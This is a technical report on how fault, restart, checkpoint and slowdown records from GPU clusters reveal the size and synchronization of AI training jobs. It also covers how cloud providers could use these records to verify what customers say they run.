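The longest time in the table is for a job on 2,048 GPUs. ByteDance's engineers found that the processes were exchanging their connection details through a slow central store and waiting for each other after setting up each communication group. Replacing the store cut the time to 361 seconds, and removing unnecessary waits brought it below five seconds. An observer who didn't know about these changes might think the job had shrunk to a tiny fraction of its size.

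A provider would have trouble isolating the NCCL setup from outside anyway. It sees the time between the launch of the programs and the first regular training traffic, which also includes loading the model and the data. For the 11,520-GPU job in the table, these stages took about four and a half minutes, and the NCCL setup accounted for only 2% of that. Li and colleagues compare this job, on 1,440 machines, with one on 384 machines that took 16 minutes. The smaller job had a much larger checkpoint to load, and preparing its data alone took more than five minutes.

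Across a whole cluster, larger jobs tend to take longer to start, but size only loosely predicts start-up time. Li and colleagues recorded more than 28,000 jobs at ByteDance over a week. Jobs on more than 100 GPUs typically took six to seven minutes from submission to training, including the wait for free machines, and smaller jobs started faster. The slowest starts took 15 minutes or more. Some delays come from equipment outside the job. When over 1,000 nodes tried to download the same package at once, the server limited their access, and a step that took most nodes about six seconds took others up to 90 seconds.

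Start-up time is most useful for comparing two jobs by the same customer that use the same model and software. If the second job's NCCL setup takes several times as long, the customer has probably added many nodes. But a provider that can time this step separately usually has software inside the job, which can normally report how many GPUs are taking part.

### When counting nodes is not enough

If the provider can see every node, counting the ones that stop together measures a job's size far more accurately than any of these estimates. Even in Meta's preemption cascade, where stops on unrelated nodes inflated the count, the error was about 20%. The interruption rate is more useful to an observer who has no records for individual nodes, such as someone who knows only when a training program restarted, or who can see a building's total power use but not each server's.

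It can also help when a job extends beyond the machines that a provider can see. Suppose a provider rents 100 nodes to a customer, and all of them repeatedly stop together. The provider suspects that they belong to a larger job with nodes at another company. Over several weeks it counts 40 stops, of which only five begin with a fault on its own nodes. If all nodes in the job are equally reliable, its 100 nodes should cause the same share of the failures as they make up of the job:

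100 nodes ÷ N = 5 ÷ 40, so N = 800 nodes

The failure rate cancels out again, so the provider does not need to know it. The uncertainty is still large because the estimate depends on only five local faults. The 95% range is about 370 to 2,400 nodes, which at least rules out a job confined to the provider's own 100 nodes.

When a job stops without a local fault, the provider can't tell a programming error or a manual restart from a hardware failure at the other company. If ten of the 40 stops were due to programming errors or manual restarts, the estimate should be 600 nodes, not 800. If the customer ran only a 100-node job with buggy code, the program could have caused all 35 stops without a local fault, and there would be no nodes elsewhere.

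## What do restarts and slowdowns show about how a job is synchronized?

Counting the nodes that stop together gives a job's size only if one failure stops the whole job. Most large training jobs still work this way, but Google has trained models with software that restarts only the part that failed, and Meta has tested a similar method on about 98,000 GPUs. An observer who counts the restarted nodes in such a job may count less than a tenth of its nodes. Slowdowns are better evidence of its size, because one slow node still delays all the others.

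### What each kind of work should look like

The table compares what should happen to different kinds of work when one node fails or slows down. The last column shows whether operators have documented each pattern or whether it is only inferred from how the work is organized.

| Kind of work | What stops after a failure | What restarts | What one slow node delays | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synchronous training | All nodes | All nodes, usually with the failed one replaced | All nodes | Published logs |
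| Training that recovers by replica | All nodes briefly, then only the failed replica | The failed replica | All nodes | One large test at Meta and summary figures from Google; reasoning for the slow node |
| Many independent experiments | The experiment on that node | That experiment | That experiment | Reasoning |
| Serving a finished model | The copy of the model on that node | That copy | That copy | Reasoning |
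| Reinforcement learning, trainer node | All trainers at once, generators later if they run out of work | The trainers | All trainers | Reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning, generator node | That generator | That generator | Usually only that generator | Reasoning |
| Training at distant sites that rarely exchange data | One site | That site | That site | Simulated failures; reasoning for the slow node |

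No operator seems to have published restart logs for independent experiments, model serving or reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, a company may use one command to start 50 independent experiments, each testing a different setting on its own node. A fault on one node then stops only that node's experiment.

A company that serves a finished model to users runs many copies of it, each on one or a few nodes. These copies do not exchange data, so they should fail separately. A fault may not cause a visible restart. *AnchorTP* (2025) describes research software that keeps a copy running after it loses a GPU by redividing the model among the remaining GPUs. The fleet's power use also rises and falls with user demand, so hundreds of copies may use less power at the same time every night without any fault.

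In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to problems, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some companies split the machines into generators, which write the answers, and trainers, which update the model. The trainers work synchronously, so a fault on one should stop them all. The generators can continue until they have filled the queue of answers or need a newer version of the model. An observer would see one group stop immediately and another go idle some minutes later, without restarting, and could easily mistake them for separate jobs.

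### Automatic retries and checkpoints on the Korean cluster

The most detailed published restart log for a fully synchronous job comes from Lablup's cluster, where Solar Open trained on 60 nodes. The job had six replicas, and in principle five could have continued after a failure, but the software didn't support this, so the whole job restarted. Finding replicas in a job's network traffic therefore does not show that the job can continue when one of them fails.

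Over 73 days, the time between the end of one session and the start of the next depended mostly on whether the restart was automatic or manual. Automatic retries had a median gap of 11 minutes, and the middle half were between 10 and 11 minutes. Manual restarts had a shorter median of 2 minutes but ranged from 0 to 430 minutes, because someone could take hours to respond at night or on a weekend.

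The operators had set the scheduler to wait about 10 minutes before each retry, and shutting down and starting up took the rest of the 11-minute gap. The scheduler would have waited just as long for a job on one node, so the gap shows that software restarted the job but doesn't show how the job's nodes worked together.

Lablup found 12 series of automatic retries with 73 attempts in total, and only four series got training going again. In one, the job trained for 25.4 hours and then failed 30 times in a row. An observer who counted these as 30 separate hardware failures would greatly overestimate the job's size. The regular gaps can prevent this mistake, because failures of different parts would come at irregular times, while restarts about 11 minutes after each stop suggest repeated attempts to recover from one problem.

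The simultaneous start of 60 nodes is also partly due to a scheduler setting. Under all-or-nothing scheduling, any job that requests 60 nodes starts on all of them at once, even if the program on each node then works alone. The simultaneous start does show that the customer wanted the nodes as a set, which usually means the job needs them all.

Checkpoints depend more directly on the training program. In the main phase of training, the GPUs were busy more than 99% of the time, except for a brief dip about every 2 hours and 13 minutes, exactly when the nodes wrote to storage. Lablup analyzed 406 of these write bursts, and in 87.9% of them at least 50 nodes wrote at once.

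Unrelated jobs would almost never do this by chance. Suppose that 60 separate jobs each write for 18 seconds every 133.5 minutes, at random times. In any 30-second period, the expected number of nodes that write is:

60 × (30 + 18) seconds ÷ 8,010 seconds = 0.36 nodes

The main alternative is a set of identical experiments that one command started together. Their first checkpoints would coincide, but small differences in speed would gradually spread out the later ones. Separate jobs that save at fixed times, such as every hour on the hour, would continue to coincide. An observer can test for both cases by checking whether the writes still coincide after several days and whether they follow the clock. The longest session on the Lablup cluster ran for 222.9 hours, enough for about 100 checkpoints.

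Lablup does not explain why fewer than 50 nodes wrote in the other 12.1% of bursts. One possible reason is that the monitoring missed the smaller writes. At each checkpoint, 48 nodes wrote about 26 gigabytes each, and the other 12 only about 2 gigabytes. If the monitoring missed those 12, it would have counted 48 nodes. Writing at the same time is good evidence that nodes share a job, but counting those nodes may understate the job's size.

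### One slow node delays the rest

Slowdowns can show how a job is synchronized even when nothing restarts, so this evidence depends less on scheduler settings. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures in training, reports that a step takes as long as its slowest required participant. If one of 256 synchronized nodes takes 9.6 seconds per step instead of 8, the other 255 spend a sixth of their time waiting.

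Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *GREYHOUND*, studied such slowdowns on a shared cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs. They were not allowed to add monitoring software to other users' jobs, so they submitted hundreds of small training jobs of their own and measured the speed of each step. They also examined a month of records from 27 large jobs:

| | One-node test jobs | Four-node test jobs | Jobs on 512–1,024 GPUs |
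|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs studied | 392 | 107 | 27 |
| Jobs that slowed down | 6 (1.5%) | 43 (40%) | 16 (59%) |
| Average length of a slowdown | 10 minutes | 24 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Average delay in finishing | 11.79% | 15.45% | 34.59% |
| Most common cause | Competition for the main processors | Network congestion | Network congestion |

Larger jobs slowed down more often, but the jobs differed in more than size. The one-node jobs did not use the network between nodes, where most of the problems occurred, and they ran for only 70 to 90 minutes, while the four-node jobs ran for about five hours.

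In one test on four GPUs, heat made a single GPU 20% slower, and the measured use of all four fell. In another, on eight GPUs across four nodes, congestion cut the speed from 0.57 steps a second to 0.41 and later to 0.31. Use of all eight GPUs fell at the same time, although none was faulty. This shared drop makes the slow part hard for an engineer to find, but it helps an observer identify which GPUs work together.

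To detect that a GPU is waiting in a collective operation, an observer needs a record of how many of its processing units are working. A record of whether the GPU is busy may show no change, because a waiting GPU still runs a small program that keeps checking for new data. The number of working units drops clearly, since NCCL's all-reduce uses only 4 of the 132 processing units on an H100, according to Salpekar and colleagues.

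GREYHOUND, the system that Wu and colleagues built, finds slow parts in three stages:

1. It records each call to NCCL and looks for a repeating pattern. If every fourth call starts the pattern again, the time between a call and its next repetition is the length of a step. A lasting change of more than 10% counts as a slowdown.
2. It compares groups of GPUs that exchange the same amount of data. If three groups need 1.5 seconds and a fourth needs 2.5, the problem is probably in the fourth.
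3. It pauses the job briefly and tests only the GPUs and links in the suspicious group.

Manual checks matched GREYHOUND's diagnosis for 498 of 499 test jobs. GREYHOUND runs inside the job, but a provider can also estimate step length from outside, using the repeating pattern in network traffic, as LLMPrism does.

Shared equipment can also slow unrelated jobs at the same time. In the eight-GPU example, the congestion came from other jobs on the same link, and those jobs may have slowed down too. An observer can distinguish this from the slowdown of a single synchronous job by checking nodes that do not use the link. In a synchronous job, those nodes slow by the same proportion as the nodes that do use it. Separate jobs on one link would slow by different amounts, depending on how much data they send.

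### Hundreds of slow steps a day

Even a job that runs normally has many slow steps. In *Holmes*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed training jobs on 352 to 8,192 GPUs at Tencent for three months. By default, they counted a step as irregular if it took at least 10% longer than the recent average. A job on 3,072 GPUs had 778 irregular steps out of 6,646 on an average day, and one on 4,096 GPUs had 1,047 out of 10,165. The two jobs never had more than three failures in a day, and on most days they had none.

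An observer could therefore link nodes to the same job much faster from slow steps than from failures. Suppose two unrelated jobs have steps of equal length, and a random 10% of each job's steps are slow. The chance that ten slow steps in one job all coincide with slow steps in the other is 0.1 to the power of 10, or one in ten billion. At 8.4 seconds a step, a job has ten slow steps in about 14 minutes. By comparison, at the failure rate of Meta's RSC-1 cluster, the observer would wait about three days for five failures of a 256-node job.

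This test requires measurements about once a second, because a slow step may last only a second longer than a normal one. Alibaba's traffic monitoring is fast enough, but Lablup's 30-second readings would miss most slow steps. The calculation also assumes that the two jobs do not share a congested link.

The share of slow steps is a poor guide to a job's size. It was about 6% on 352 GPUs and 17% on 8,192. If every GPU had caused slow steps independently and at the same rate, the share on 8,192 GPUs would have been about 75%. The share was also slightly lower for the job on 4,096 GPUs (10.3%) than for the one on 3,072 (11.7%).

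Irregular steps leave no error logs. At Tencent, engineers needed more than four hours to find the cause in 86.2% of cases, and the job on 8,192 GPUs lost 32.38 hours to slow steps in a month. Yao and colleagues' system, also called Holmes, identifies communication operations that took unusually long, then traces the chain of waiting operations back to the first slow one. It found the right device in 97.21% of simulated cases, and a prototype took at most 30.3 seconds.

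One of Tencent's slowdowns shows another way to draw the wrong conclusion. A job on 4,096 GPUs lost about a sixth of its speed because a new version of Tencent's network monitoring software was using too much processor time on some of the machines. If a provider installs such an update everywhere, many unrelated jobs could slow down on the same day, though they would not have the same slow steps.

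*EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba ran a service for diagnosing slowdowns for a year and a half on clusters with about 100,000 GPUs, with a 97.5% success rate. Like other providers' straggler detection, the service needs data from inside the training program.

### How Meta restarts one replica

In Meta's fault-tolerant method, each replica of the model can fail and recover separately. The test on about 98,000 GPUs used 12 replicas, each with 8,192 GPUs, in four data center buildings. If a GPU in replica 12 fails, the method works as follows:

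1. The rest of replica 12 cannot continue, and the other 11 replicas wait for its gradients. They stop waiting after 60 seconds, or about three normal steps.
2. In each of the 11 replicas, one GPU acts as leader and asks the others whether they finished exchanging gradients. If all of them did, the replica updates its parameters. Otherwise it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
3. The leaders agree on which replicas are still working, and these replicas connect to each other again. Training continues on 11 replicas, with a twelfth less text in each step.
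4. Meanwhile, a spare replaces the failed GPU, and all 8,192 GPUs in replica 12 restart.
5. Replica 12 reports that it has fallen behind. If the others are about to start step 100, it copies the state of the model after step 99 from them while they calculate their gradients for step 100.
6. At the end of step 100, replica 12 has no gradients of its own, so it contributes zeros. All 12 replicas receive the same sum and begin step 101 together.

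The returning replica can send zeros because they do not change the sum of the gradients. If three working replicas have gradients of 2, 5 and 1 for some parameter and the returning replica sends 0, all four receive 8. The returning replica has already copied the parameter's current value, so the same update gives it the same new value as the others. The others do not have to wait for it to repeat the steps it missed.

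Salpekar and colleagues report a three-minute stall, but their detailed measurements add up to about 4.7 minutes. After they deliberately stopped one replica, the others took about three minutes to resume training. When the stopped replica returned, the next step took two minutes instead of 20 seconds, which added another 100 seconds.

This total includes two avoidable 45-second delays, one from a bug and one from software that prevents sudden changes in power use. Without them, it would be just over three minutes. Meta fixed the bug and found a solution for the other delay, but had not yet repeated the test.

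The effective training time of 80% that Meta expects from this method, up from 44% with full restarts, is a calculation, not a measurement. It assumes a failure every 18 minutes and ten minutes to repair a replica:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

Out of every 18 minutes, all 12 replicas train for 8 minutes, 11 train for 7, and none train for 3. The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which is probably a misprint, because 11/18 would give an effective training time of 68%. With the measured stall of 4.7 minutes instead of 3, effective training time would be just over 71%. If failures came only every 50 minutes, as the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job implies, the method would raise effective training time from 80% to 93%.

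### A replica that looks like a whole job

An observer of Meta's test would get very different sizes from different records. At eight GPUs to a node, each replica has 1,024 nodes and the whole job has 12,288:

| Record | Nodes it points to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program exits and restarts | 1,024 | Only the failed replica restarts |
| Large checkpoint writes | 1,024 | One replica saves the model for all of them |
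| Network traffic just after the failure | 12,288 | All replicas stall |
| Power use just after the failure | Up to 12,288 | All replicas stall, but power smoothing may hide it |
| Slow steps | 12,288 | All replicas exchange gradients at every step |

Observing more failures would not correct an estimate based on restarts. With a failure every 18 minutes, spread evenly over the 12 replicas, each replica would restart about every 3.6 hours. The observer would see 12 sets of nodes restarting separately and would have good reason to think they were 12 jobs.

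The checkpoint records would appear to confirm this mistake. All replicas hold the same model, so only one has to write it to storage, and it does so every 100 steps, or about every half hour. The other 11 save only small records of how far they have read in the training data. On the Lablup cluster, which also had replicas, nearly all nodes wrote at each checkpoint. The number of nodes that write together therefore depends on how the software divides the saving.

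An observer has the best chance of seeing the whole job during the stall after each failure, when traffic stops or falls for about three minutes on all 12,288 nodes, not only on the 1,024 that later restart. But the replicas are in four buildings, so an observer with records from one building may see only a few of them. Meta also plans to shorten the stall by detecting failures faster.

Slow steps are still useful for showing how a job is synchronized, because the replicas have to wait for each other's gradients. A slow node in one replica should therefore delay all 12. No one has published measurements of this for ordinary stragglers in Meta's system, but the 100-second delay when the stopped replica rejoined is an example of the same effect.

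Even when a job restarts completely, the replaced nodes can reveal something about how the job is divided. Wan and colleagues report that after some hangs, ByteDance removes parallel groups, which are sets of machines that share one part of the work. If an operator repeatedly replaces eight nodes at once, each group may consist of eight nodes. The replacements do not show how many groups there are.

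### How common is partial recovery?

The clearest production example is Google's training of its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center. When part of the system fails, training automatically continues without the affected sets of chips, called slices. Each interruption delays training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more if the whole job had to wait for healthy machines.

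While a failed slice recovers, the job runs at about 97% of its normal speed. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, the slice contains about 3% of the job's chips, so an observer who counted only the machines that restarted would miss about 97% of the job.

Hardware failures interrupted this run several times an hour, yet the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining 6.6%, or roughly two minutes an hour, went to switching to a different number of slices. The other half went to rare cases in which partial recovery failed. Those cases may have stopped the entire job, so an observer who watched long enough might eventually see the job's full size.

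*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) calls this training synchronous. The term is accurate because the participating slices still combine their gradients, but one failure need not stop them all. An observer who knows only that a customer trains synchronously therefore doesn't know how the job recovers.

Jouppi and colleagues also describe optical switches that let the scheduler assemble a job from racks of 64 chips anywhere in the system. In Google's newest training system, four jobs of 2,048 chips each leave 16 racks as spares. Google may therefore replace a whole rack of 16 servers rather than a single node.

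Google improved its recovery in stages. *Gemini* (2023) reports that, for an earlier generation of models, the system kept copies of the training state in memory and restored it from an intact copy after a failure. This raised the share of time spent on useful training from 85% to 97% for the largest job.

Outside Google and Meta, the public evidence is mainly demonstrations. PyTorch's torchft library lets the remaining replicas continue training after one fails. Wright, Huang and colleagues tested it with the cloud company Crusoe in *Fault Tolerant Llama*, causing a failure about every 15 seconds. The model kept training without checkpoints, though recovering replicas did not contribute.

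Cloud and chip companies are making the method easier to use. Oracle shows customers how to run torchft with an 8-billion-parameter model. The example also uses all-or-nothing scheduling, so nodes that must start together may later restart separately. AMD's *Fault tolerance and elastic training* covers torchft and a second option, which restarts the failed processes without ending the job or asking the scheduler for nodes again. With that option, a failure might not appear in the scheduler's records.

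Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Resilient Large-Scale Training* that they used torchft on hundreds of AMD GPUs, but they write that current systems with AMD's software often still restart from a checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues likewise describe most large training systems as fully synchronous. Neither group gives a percentage, and no one seems to have surveyed how many jobs use partial recovery.

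More radical methods exist only as proposals. In *SPARe*, several groups of nodes hold the same training data, so if a node fails, the other groups can supply its contribution. Simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs suggest that this would reduce training time by 40% to 50% compared with ordinary replication, although each step requires two to three times as much computation. A job using this method would stop less often than expected for its size.

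An observer can reasonably start by assuming that one failure stops the whole job if the job runs on a few thousand GPUs. That assumption is less safe for a job that may use tens of thousands, because a full restart wastes the most computing time at that scale, which gives companies the strongest reason to avoid it. The number of nodes that restart together is then only a minimum for the job's size.

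### Sites that rarely exchange data

The parts of a job can depend on each other even when they are far apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 run covered several data centers, and its slices, or groups of chips, still had to wait for each other. But some newer methods let distant groups train separately and combine their results only occasionally.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tests this with up to eight groups, called learners. The method needs about a hundredth of the network capacity of data-parallel training that can continue after losing some of its chips. In one simulation with 1.2 million chips, each chip failed once a year on average, so a chip failed somewhere about every 26 seconds. A learner that recovers rejoins with an out-of-date version of the model, and the others do not have to stop for it.

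Restarts and slow steps would then not reliably connect the learners. Each learner would look like a separate synchronous job, so an observer might count eight jobs. These tests simulated the failures, so there are no hardware logs to check this against. Traffic between the sites could still show that the learners belong together, but an observer might have to collect it for much longer than the one minute LLMPrism needs for an ordinary job.

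## What could fault records add to a check on what a customer says it runs?

Many AI developers rent the GPUs they use, so researchers have proposed that cloud providers help enforce AI rules by checking what their customers run. None of the proposals discussed here appears to use fault or restart records as evidence. Those records could help determine whether a large group of GPUs is training one model or many, which most of the proposed measurements don't establish.

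### Classifying work and counting computation

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical law that requires developers to notify the government before training a model with more than a certain amount of computation. In the example, a customer tells its provider that it is training several small models, not one large one. The provider checks whether the customer's use of the machines fits that statement and investigates if it does not.

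Heim and colleagues divide this check into two tasks. Workload classification determines what kind of work the machines do, such as training a model, serving a finished one or running a scientific simulation. Compute accounting estimates how many calculations the work used. The simplest estimate needs little more than billing records:

operations = number of GPUs × peak operations per second × seconds × utilization

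Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100 GPUs for 90 days at 34% utilization, meaning 34% of the GPUs' peak speed. At the same utilization, a customer with 256 nodes, or 2,048 GPUs, would need about seven years. It could reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU AI Act adds duties for general-purpose models, in less than nine months. But if it divided those operations equally among 256 models, each would receive only about 4 × 10^22. Compute accounting gives the total, which is an upper limit for any one model, so the provider still has to find out how the customer divided it.

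The total is also uncertain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

Heim and colleagues argue that providers already have most of the data they need for both tasks, including billing records, power use and network traffic. They cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. But the researchers who built such classifiers mostly tested them on workloads they ran themselves, on a few types of hardware, so real customers' workloads may be harder to classify. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

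### What the newer methods can tell

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that states could use to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. They also use a stricter form of compute accounting, in which the declared work must explain nearly all the computation that the sensors indicate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the same idea to a developer who wants to prove that it did not train a large model. The developer accounts for everything its machines did and shows that no capacity was left over to train one.

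Three papers tested whether measurements of a GPU reveal training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine standard GPU readings, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the GPU's power cables. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe, but the detector learned only the current pattern of the declared work and raised an alarm when the current departed from it.

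| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, at most eight GPUs together | One H200 | One H200 |
| Length of each sample | 5 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, within hours of continuous recording |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | Detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, after a median of 3 seconds |
| False alarms | 3.06% of samples without training | Not given as a single rate | One in 8.8 hours of declared work |

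On a large cluster, these error rates would produce many false alarms. If 2,048 GPUs only served finished models, a false positive rate of 3.06% would wrongly flag about 63 of them at any time. One false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean almost four a minute across the cluster, although a single alarm is not enough to establish a rate. Kimpson's method also needs a complete record of the declared work. When the record left out idle time, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of that time.

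Accuracy can also fall when a customer disguises its work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 43% to 87% of the hardest disguises when it had not been trained on them.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would not settle the 256-node example. The customer says it is training models, so the detector should find training on all 2,048 GPUs whether they work on one model or 256.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips with secure identities that would exchange data only with approved chips, which would let a developer prove how many GPUs it had connected. No single device can easily provide this information today, because a server or switch generally has information only about its direct neighbors. The paper treats hardware failures as a difficulty for such a system, since operators must be able to replace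 broken chips. It does not suggest using the failures as evidence.

Heim and colleagues come closest to proposing fault records. They mention that every provider must have status reports on "individual machines and network switches" to keep its clusters healthy, but do not explain what a verifier could learn from a fault or restart.

Cloud providers had limited legal duties in 2026. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 would have made them identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but it was revoked in January 2025. In April 2026, Ansari found that the US, the EU and the UK all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to verify them.

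### Fault records compared with other evidence

The table compares fault and restart records with the three sources of evidence that the proposals use most:

| Record | Does it exist already? | How soon does it help? | What does it disclose? | How often does it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Yes, at every provider | At once | The customer's identity, machines and hours | Rarely about what the customer rented, but it gives only an upper limit on job size |
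| Power | Yes for servers; probes on single GPUs are experimental | Within seconds | When machines work, and often what kind of work they do | 3.06% false positives in a test that combined power with other readings |
| Network traffic | Total traffic, usually; records of who sent data to whom, at some providers | In about a minute | Which nodes work together and how they divide the model | No errors in a test with 19 jobs |
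| Faults and restarts | Yes, though the customer may hold part of them | After days or weeks | The job's approximate size, timing and setbacks | Unknown for joint stops; counts of interruptions gave a range that missed the true size of three out of six jobs |

Checking a customer's claim against fault records is slow because the provider has to wait for failures. At 2.3 failures per 1,000 node-days, the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a job on 256 nodes stops every 1.7 days on average. A job on 16 nodes stops about once in 27 days, so it may finish before its first failure.

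The main advantage of fault records is that a provider may still have them even if it kept no traffic records, because operators need them for repairs.

Restart records could also help with compute accounting. On the Lablup cluster, the job lost about an hour and a half at each stop. Four stops a week would add up to six hours, or 3.6% of the week. If the customer declared only the training it kept, this time could look like undeclared work, and the restart records would explain it. Baker and colleagues warn that a customer might claim to have repeated more work than it did, to make its declared total match the measured one. If the customer blamed hardware failures, the restart records should show enough stops to account for the repeated work.

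### Four stops of 256 nodes

Suppose a customer rents 256 nodes and says it runs a separate eight-GPU training job on each. The provider's log shows that all 256 nodes stopped together four times in one week. The provider wants to know whether the customer was running one large job or whether shared outages, such as a storage failure, stopped 256 separate jobs.

The calculation needs several assumptions:

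- Each node fails 2.3 times per 1,000 days, and in a large job, one failure stops all 256 nodes.
- Shared outages stop all 256 nodes once every 30 days on average. This rate is invented, because no published figure seems to exist.
- Failures and outages are independent of each other.
- The customer did not stop the nodes deliberately, for example to update their software.

The expected number of joint stops in the week is then:

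One large job: 256 nodes × 7 days × 0.0023 = 4.12

Independent jobs: 7 days ÷ 30 days = 0.233

For simplicity, the first figure leaves out shared outages, which would also stop a large job but hardly change the result. If the average is m, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly four stops as e^(−m) × m⁴ ÷ 24:

One large job: e^(−4.12) × 4.12⁴ ÷ 24 = 19.5%

Independent jobs: e^(−0.233) × 0.233⁴ ÷ 24 = 0.0098%

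Four joint stops are about 2,000 times as likely with one large job as with independent jobs. This likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second.

The odds that the customer's statement is false can be lower than 2,000 to 1, because most customers may be honest. If one in 100 customers who make such a statement really runs one large job, the odds before the provider looks at the log are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 2,000 gives about 20 to 1, or a 95% chance of one large job. That leaves a 5% chance of error, which Heim and colleagues say may be too high for a report to a regulator.

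### If the four stops had one cause

Now suppose that one faulty part caused all four stops. It could be a bad node in one large job, or a switch that the independent jobs share. If such repeats are equally likely in both cases, the provider has seen only one independent event, and the chance of exactly one is e^(−m) × m:

One large job: e^(−4.12) × 4.12 = 6.7%

Independent jobs: e^(−0.233) × 0.233 = 18.5%

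The likelihood ratio falls from 2,000 to 0.36, so the log now slightly supports the customer. A job on 256 nodes should have had about four separate failures during the week, not one.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed rates:

| Node failures per 1,000 node-days | Shared outages | Likelihood ratio, four causes | Likelihood ratio, one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | One a month | 2,000 | 0.36 |
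| 2.3 | One a week | 13 | 0.18 |
| 6.5 | One a month | 70 | 0.0006 |
| 6.5 | One a week | 0.4 | 0.0003 |

Meta's RSC-1 cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days. At that rate, a large job would stop almost 12 times a week, so four stops would be surprisingly few. A provider should therefore use its own cluster's outage and failure rates and find out what caused each stop before it relies on the ratio.

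The provider can learn more by looking for nodes that stopped alone. If the 256 jobs were independent, about four nodes should have failed during the week, each stopping only its own job. At the lower failure rate, the chance of seeing no such failures is e^(−4.12), or 1.6%. If the log is complete and shows none, the likelihood ratio rises about 60-fold, which would raise the one-cause result from 0.36 to 22. Independent jobs that lasted less than a week would also have ended at different times. If one node failed and the other 255 kept training, it is very unlikely that all 256 were running one fully synchronous job.

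Even a high ratio is better treated as a reason to ask the customer for an explanation than as proof of a false statement. If the nodes are still running, the provider can also check their network traffic.

### Are fault records confidential?

Fault and restart records contain error codes, times and device addresses, but no model, training data or program code. Rahman and Tajdari make a similar argument about the GPU readings they use, which show the work's physical effects but not its content. Fault records probably reveal less than some alternatives. Gargiulo and Kulp, for example, cite research that recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks from physical signals.

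A competitor could still learn a lot from a fault log. If the same 256 nodes stop and restart together from March to May, the competitor can tell roughly how large the training run is, when it began and how long it has lasted. With the formula for compute accounting, the competitor could also estimate the computation used to train the new model. Twenty failed restarts in a row would suggest that the model may be late.

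Companies have published some information from these records. Meta published the causes of its Llama 3 interruptions, but only after training had finished, and Alibaba published figures only for its own team's jobs. The timing of a run is probably most sensitive while the run is in progress, which is also when a regulator would most want to check it.

Keeping the records with the provider does not fully protect the customer, because the provider may be a competitor. Google rents out machines and also trains its own models. Heim and colleagues point to the close ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. A provider needs fault records for repairs, but its contracts could bar the staff who develop its models from seeing them.

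*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that some ways of verifying customers' work could enable far-reaching monitoring and control of AI chips. It suggests limiting a regulator's powers, for example by letting data flow only for voluntary verification. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For the customer with 256 nodes, that report could give the number of times nodes stopped together and the likely causes, without the full log. The customer would need access to the same evidence to dispute the report. It could also respond with its own scheduler records, which would list 256 separate jobs if its statement was true.
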